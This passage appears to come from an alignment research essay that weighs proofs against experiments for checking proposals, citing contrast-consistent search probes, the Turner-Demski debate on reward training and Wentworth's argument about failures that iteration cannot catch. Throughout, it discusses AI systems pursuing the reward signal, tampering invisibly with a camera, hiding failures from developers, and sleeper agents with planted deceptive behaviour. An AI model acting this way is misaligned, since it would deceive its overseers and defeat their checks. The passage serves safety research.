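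The dates show how quickly each kind of check can work. The general objection to consistency checks was a year old when contrast-consistent search appeared in December 2022. According to Farquhar and colleagues, another researcher suggested in the same month that a language model might have many truth-like features because it can play many roles. In March 2023 a third researcher built several different probes, all with good scores and high accuracy. The theorems and the experiments with random words followed in December 2023. The proof of the first theorem is short enough that someone could have written it before training any probe, and it would have shown what to test first.

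### Newer methods in 2026

Some newer work trains the model itself to disclose information it has. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to do this, whereas earlier methods trained a separate decoder to interpret the activations. The persona has direct access to the model's internal state. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes the model to many levels of oversight during training, in the hope that in deployment it will behave as it would for an ideal evaluator, even though training never included one.

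A breaker can use an old counterexample against both. People still decide what counts as a good disclosure or a better evaluator, so the model could learn to give answers that an unusually well-informed person would accept. Such a model would match the training data and fail only where it knows more than any such person. Finding out whether training produces that behaviour takes an experiment, and a good one would include facts that none of the simulated evaluators could find out.

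Any test of this kind also needs to show that looking inside the model works better than asking it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines this comparison. In the original test of contrast-consistent search, the advantage of looking inside was four percentage points.

In 2021, people had to judge case by case whether a model "really knew" something. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have since stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge precisely, using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, observations and goals affect each other. With an exact definition, theorists would have a statement to try to prove, and experimenters could work out what to measure.

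### Turner's objection to rejecting simple methods

The experiments with probes give some support to Alex Turner's complaint about the builder and breaker game. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he argued that players keep rejecting approaches because of speculative dangers until they are left exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". By then they may have rejected the simple methods most likely to work.

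Turner's example was an agent that first learns from a large amount of text and from imitating people, and that developers then reward for approaching diamonds. A breaker would object that the agent may learn to pursue the reward signal itself. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't yet have a detailed model of its own training when the rewards began. If the first rewards strengthened the part that represents diamonds, the agent would soon earn its rewards using that part, and training would put little pressure on it to develop another part that pursues the signal.

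Turner admitted that he might be wrong. He complained that people hear the breaker's objection and conclude that simple reward training won't work, when they could ask under what conditions the problem occurs. He suggested an experiment to find out, in which researchers identify the features that influence the network's decisions before the reward training and then watch which ones the training strengthens.

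Abram Demski replied that the game already lets a builder do this. He thinks of the game as a tree search in which players can return to a branch that looked unpromising earlier. He suspected that Turner had seen people treat counterexamples as final and forget to go back.

Turner largely accepted this. He said that he was criticising the method as he remembered people using it, and he agreed with Demski's guess that his main point was that experiments can resolve some of the uncertainty. They still disagreed about the diamond example, for more specific reasons:

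- Demski argued that in a large enough network, some part may pursue the training signal by chance from the beginning. Training would then have to favour the part that cares about diamonds over that one.
- Turner answered that training first strengthens whatever improves the results fastest, which is usually something simple. The agent might model its training eventually, but by then it would already care about diamonds.
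- Turner added that if Demski's argument worked, it would apply to every possible training signal, and he didn't think Demski believed that.
- Demski said he would consider the problem of deceptive agents basically solved if somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably ruled out networks that model their own training. As far as he knew, nobody had found one.

Turner's experiment could test part of this on current models. Demski compared relying on such a result for future systems to inferring what lies beyond the next hill by examining only this side. Turner's view depends on current networks being broadly similar to future, highly capable ones, and Demski was unwilling to rely on that similarity.

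Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by running the experiment on models of several sizes. If networks gradually represented more of their own training as they grew, researchers might anticipate the change. A sudden change in models larger than those tested would still surprise them.

### What theorists leave to experiments

Even Christiano, who started from paper, expected to need experiments for several things. In *My research methodology* he mentions:

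- whether models can do the tasks a scheme relies on, such as predicting some of people's preferences, easily enough;
- how much extra computation the scheme needs, and how this changes with the size of the model;
- whether real training differs from the simplified picture on paper in a way that conceals a failure;
- whether developers can write the code, fix it and collect the data at a reasonable cost.

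He considers the first of these unusually easy to test, because if a model from 2021 can do a task, later models probably can too. But if a 2021 model never tampers with a camera, a later one still may, since it may have abilities the older model lacked. Experimenters can therefore be more confident when they report that a model *can* do something than when they report that it doesn't.

Christiano wanted experiments to run alongside the theory partly because they could reveal facts that make alignment easier, and partly because teams need practice in applying alignment methods to real systems. Christiano and colleagues also thought theory helps experimenters, who can decide what to measure once they know where the best schemes could break down. For example, Farquhar and colleagues designed the random-word experiment after proving that an arbitrary property could get a perfect score.

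### Failures that no current experiment can show

John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that researchers who want to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe should concentrate on the cases experiments can't handle. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this process works for AI, we will probably be all right, so a catastrophe is most likely where it fails.

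Running experiments and fixing the failures they reveal doesn't work if a failure appears only in a much more capable system and leaves no time to fix it. It also doesn't work if the system hides the failure, because the developers see a good result and have no reason to change anything. Both problems occur together in the camera scheme.

This is a good argument for studying such failures, but it doesn't show that people can find them on paper. A critic may be unable to imagine what a much more capable system would do. The argument also depends on how likely people are to fix the ordinary failures. If they are short of time or careless, a catastrophe could come from a problem that a routine experiment would have revealed.

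A worst-case argument can also make a problem look harder than it is in practice. For example, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest route through any set of cities, but there are fast methods for some restricted versions of the problem. Similarly, a scheme might work for the networks people train even if no scheme works for every possible network. Researchers who abandon a scheme at the first convincing counterexample won't find out whether it works for the networks people train.

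Experimenters can partly avoid Wentworth's problem by planting the failure themselves, as they did with wrong answers in the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues also mention researchers who trained "sleeper agents", models that behave deceptively in particular circumstances, and others who tried to detect them. As with the errors planted in medical papers, the experimenter knows what a detector should find. But a planted failure may be easier to detect than one that arises unintentionally in training, so these tests are more informative when a detector misses the failure than when it catches it.

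Developers' experiments on their own methods can miss flaws in current systems too. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine published defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 more and defeated all of them.

### How to choose the next check

Once a proposal has survived some criticism, a researcher has to decide whether to look for another counterexample, attempt a proof or run an experiment. It helps to first write down the exact claim the builder and the breaker disagree about.

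| What they disagree about | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions | Does a perfect consistency score mean that a probe has found the truth? | A proof or a small counterexample |
| What training produces in current models | Does the probe learn the answer or a random word? | An experiment with conditions chosen by a critic |
| How much a scheme costs | Does it need 1.01 or 101 times as much computation? | Measurements on models of several sizes |
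| What a far more capable system would do | Could it tamper with a camera invisibly? | A detailed failure story, then a planted version in a current model |

Some disagreements belong in more than one row. Researchers settled one part of the argument about contrast-consistent search with a proof and another with experiments. The problem of obfuscated arguments in debate could also be described in general terms on paper, but only debates between people showed how common it was in ordinary questions.

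The next step is to ask whether a current model could show the failure. If it couldn't, a successful experiment provides no evidence against that failure. In the example at the beginning of this section, a surviving proposal had a 21% chance of being sound. If every remaining flaw required a more capable system, the experiment would leave that chance at 21%. Before relying on a good result, the experimenters should plant the failure and confirm that their test detects it.

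Cost comes next. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check on paper takes one week and rejects half of the proposals, while an experiment takes eight weeks and rejects 60%. If a rejected proposal needs no further check and the two results are independent, the average times are

- paper first: 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 weeks;
- experiment first: 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 8.4 weeks.

Now suppose someone can run a rough version of the experiment in one working day, and it still rejects 60%. Running the experiment first takes 0.6 weeks on average, compared with 1.1 weeks if the paper check comes first. Speed was one reason Christiano and colleagues preferred paper in 2021. That reason weakens as better tools make experiments faster, so researchers should redo the calculation for each proposal. They should also account for false alarms, since either check can reject a scheme that would have worked.

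Finally, before the check, both sides should write down what result would change their plans. For Turner's diamond experiment, the builder might agree to abandon simple reward training if larger models increasingly strengthened features that represent the training process. The breaker might agree to treat that danger as unlikely in the next generation of models if those features stayed weak at every size tested. If the breaker would still reject the scheme after that result because the next generation might be different, the experiment won't settle the disagreement. They should then look for a more specific prediction about what would change between generations.
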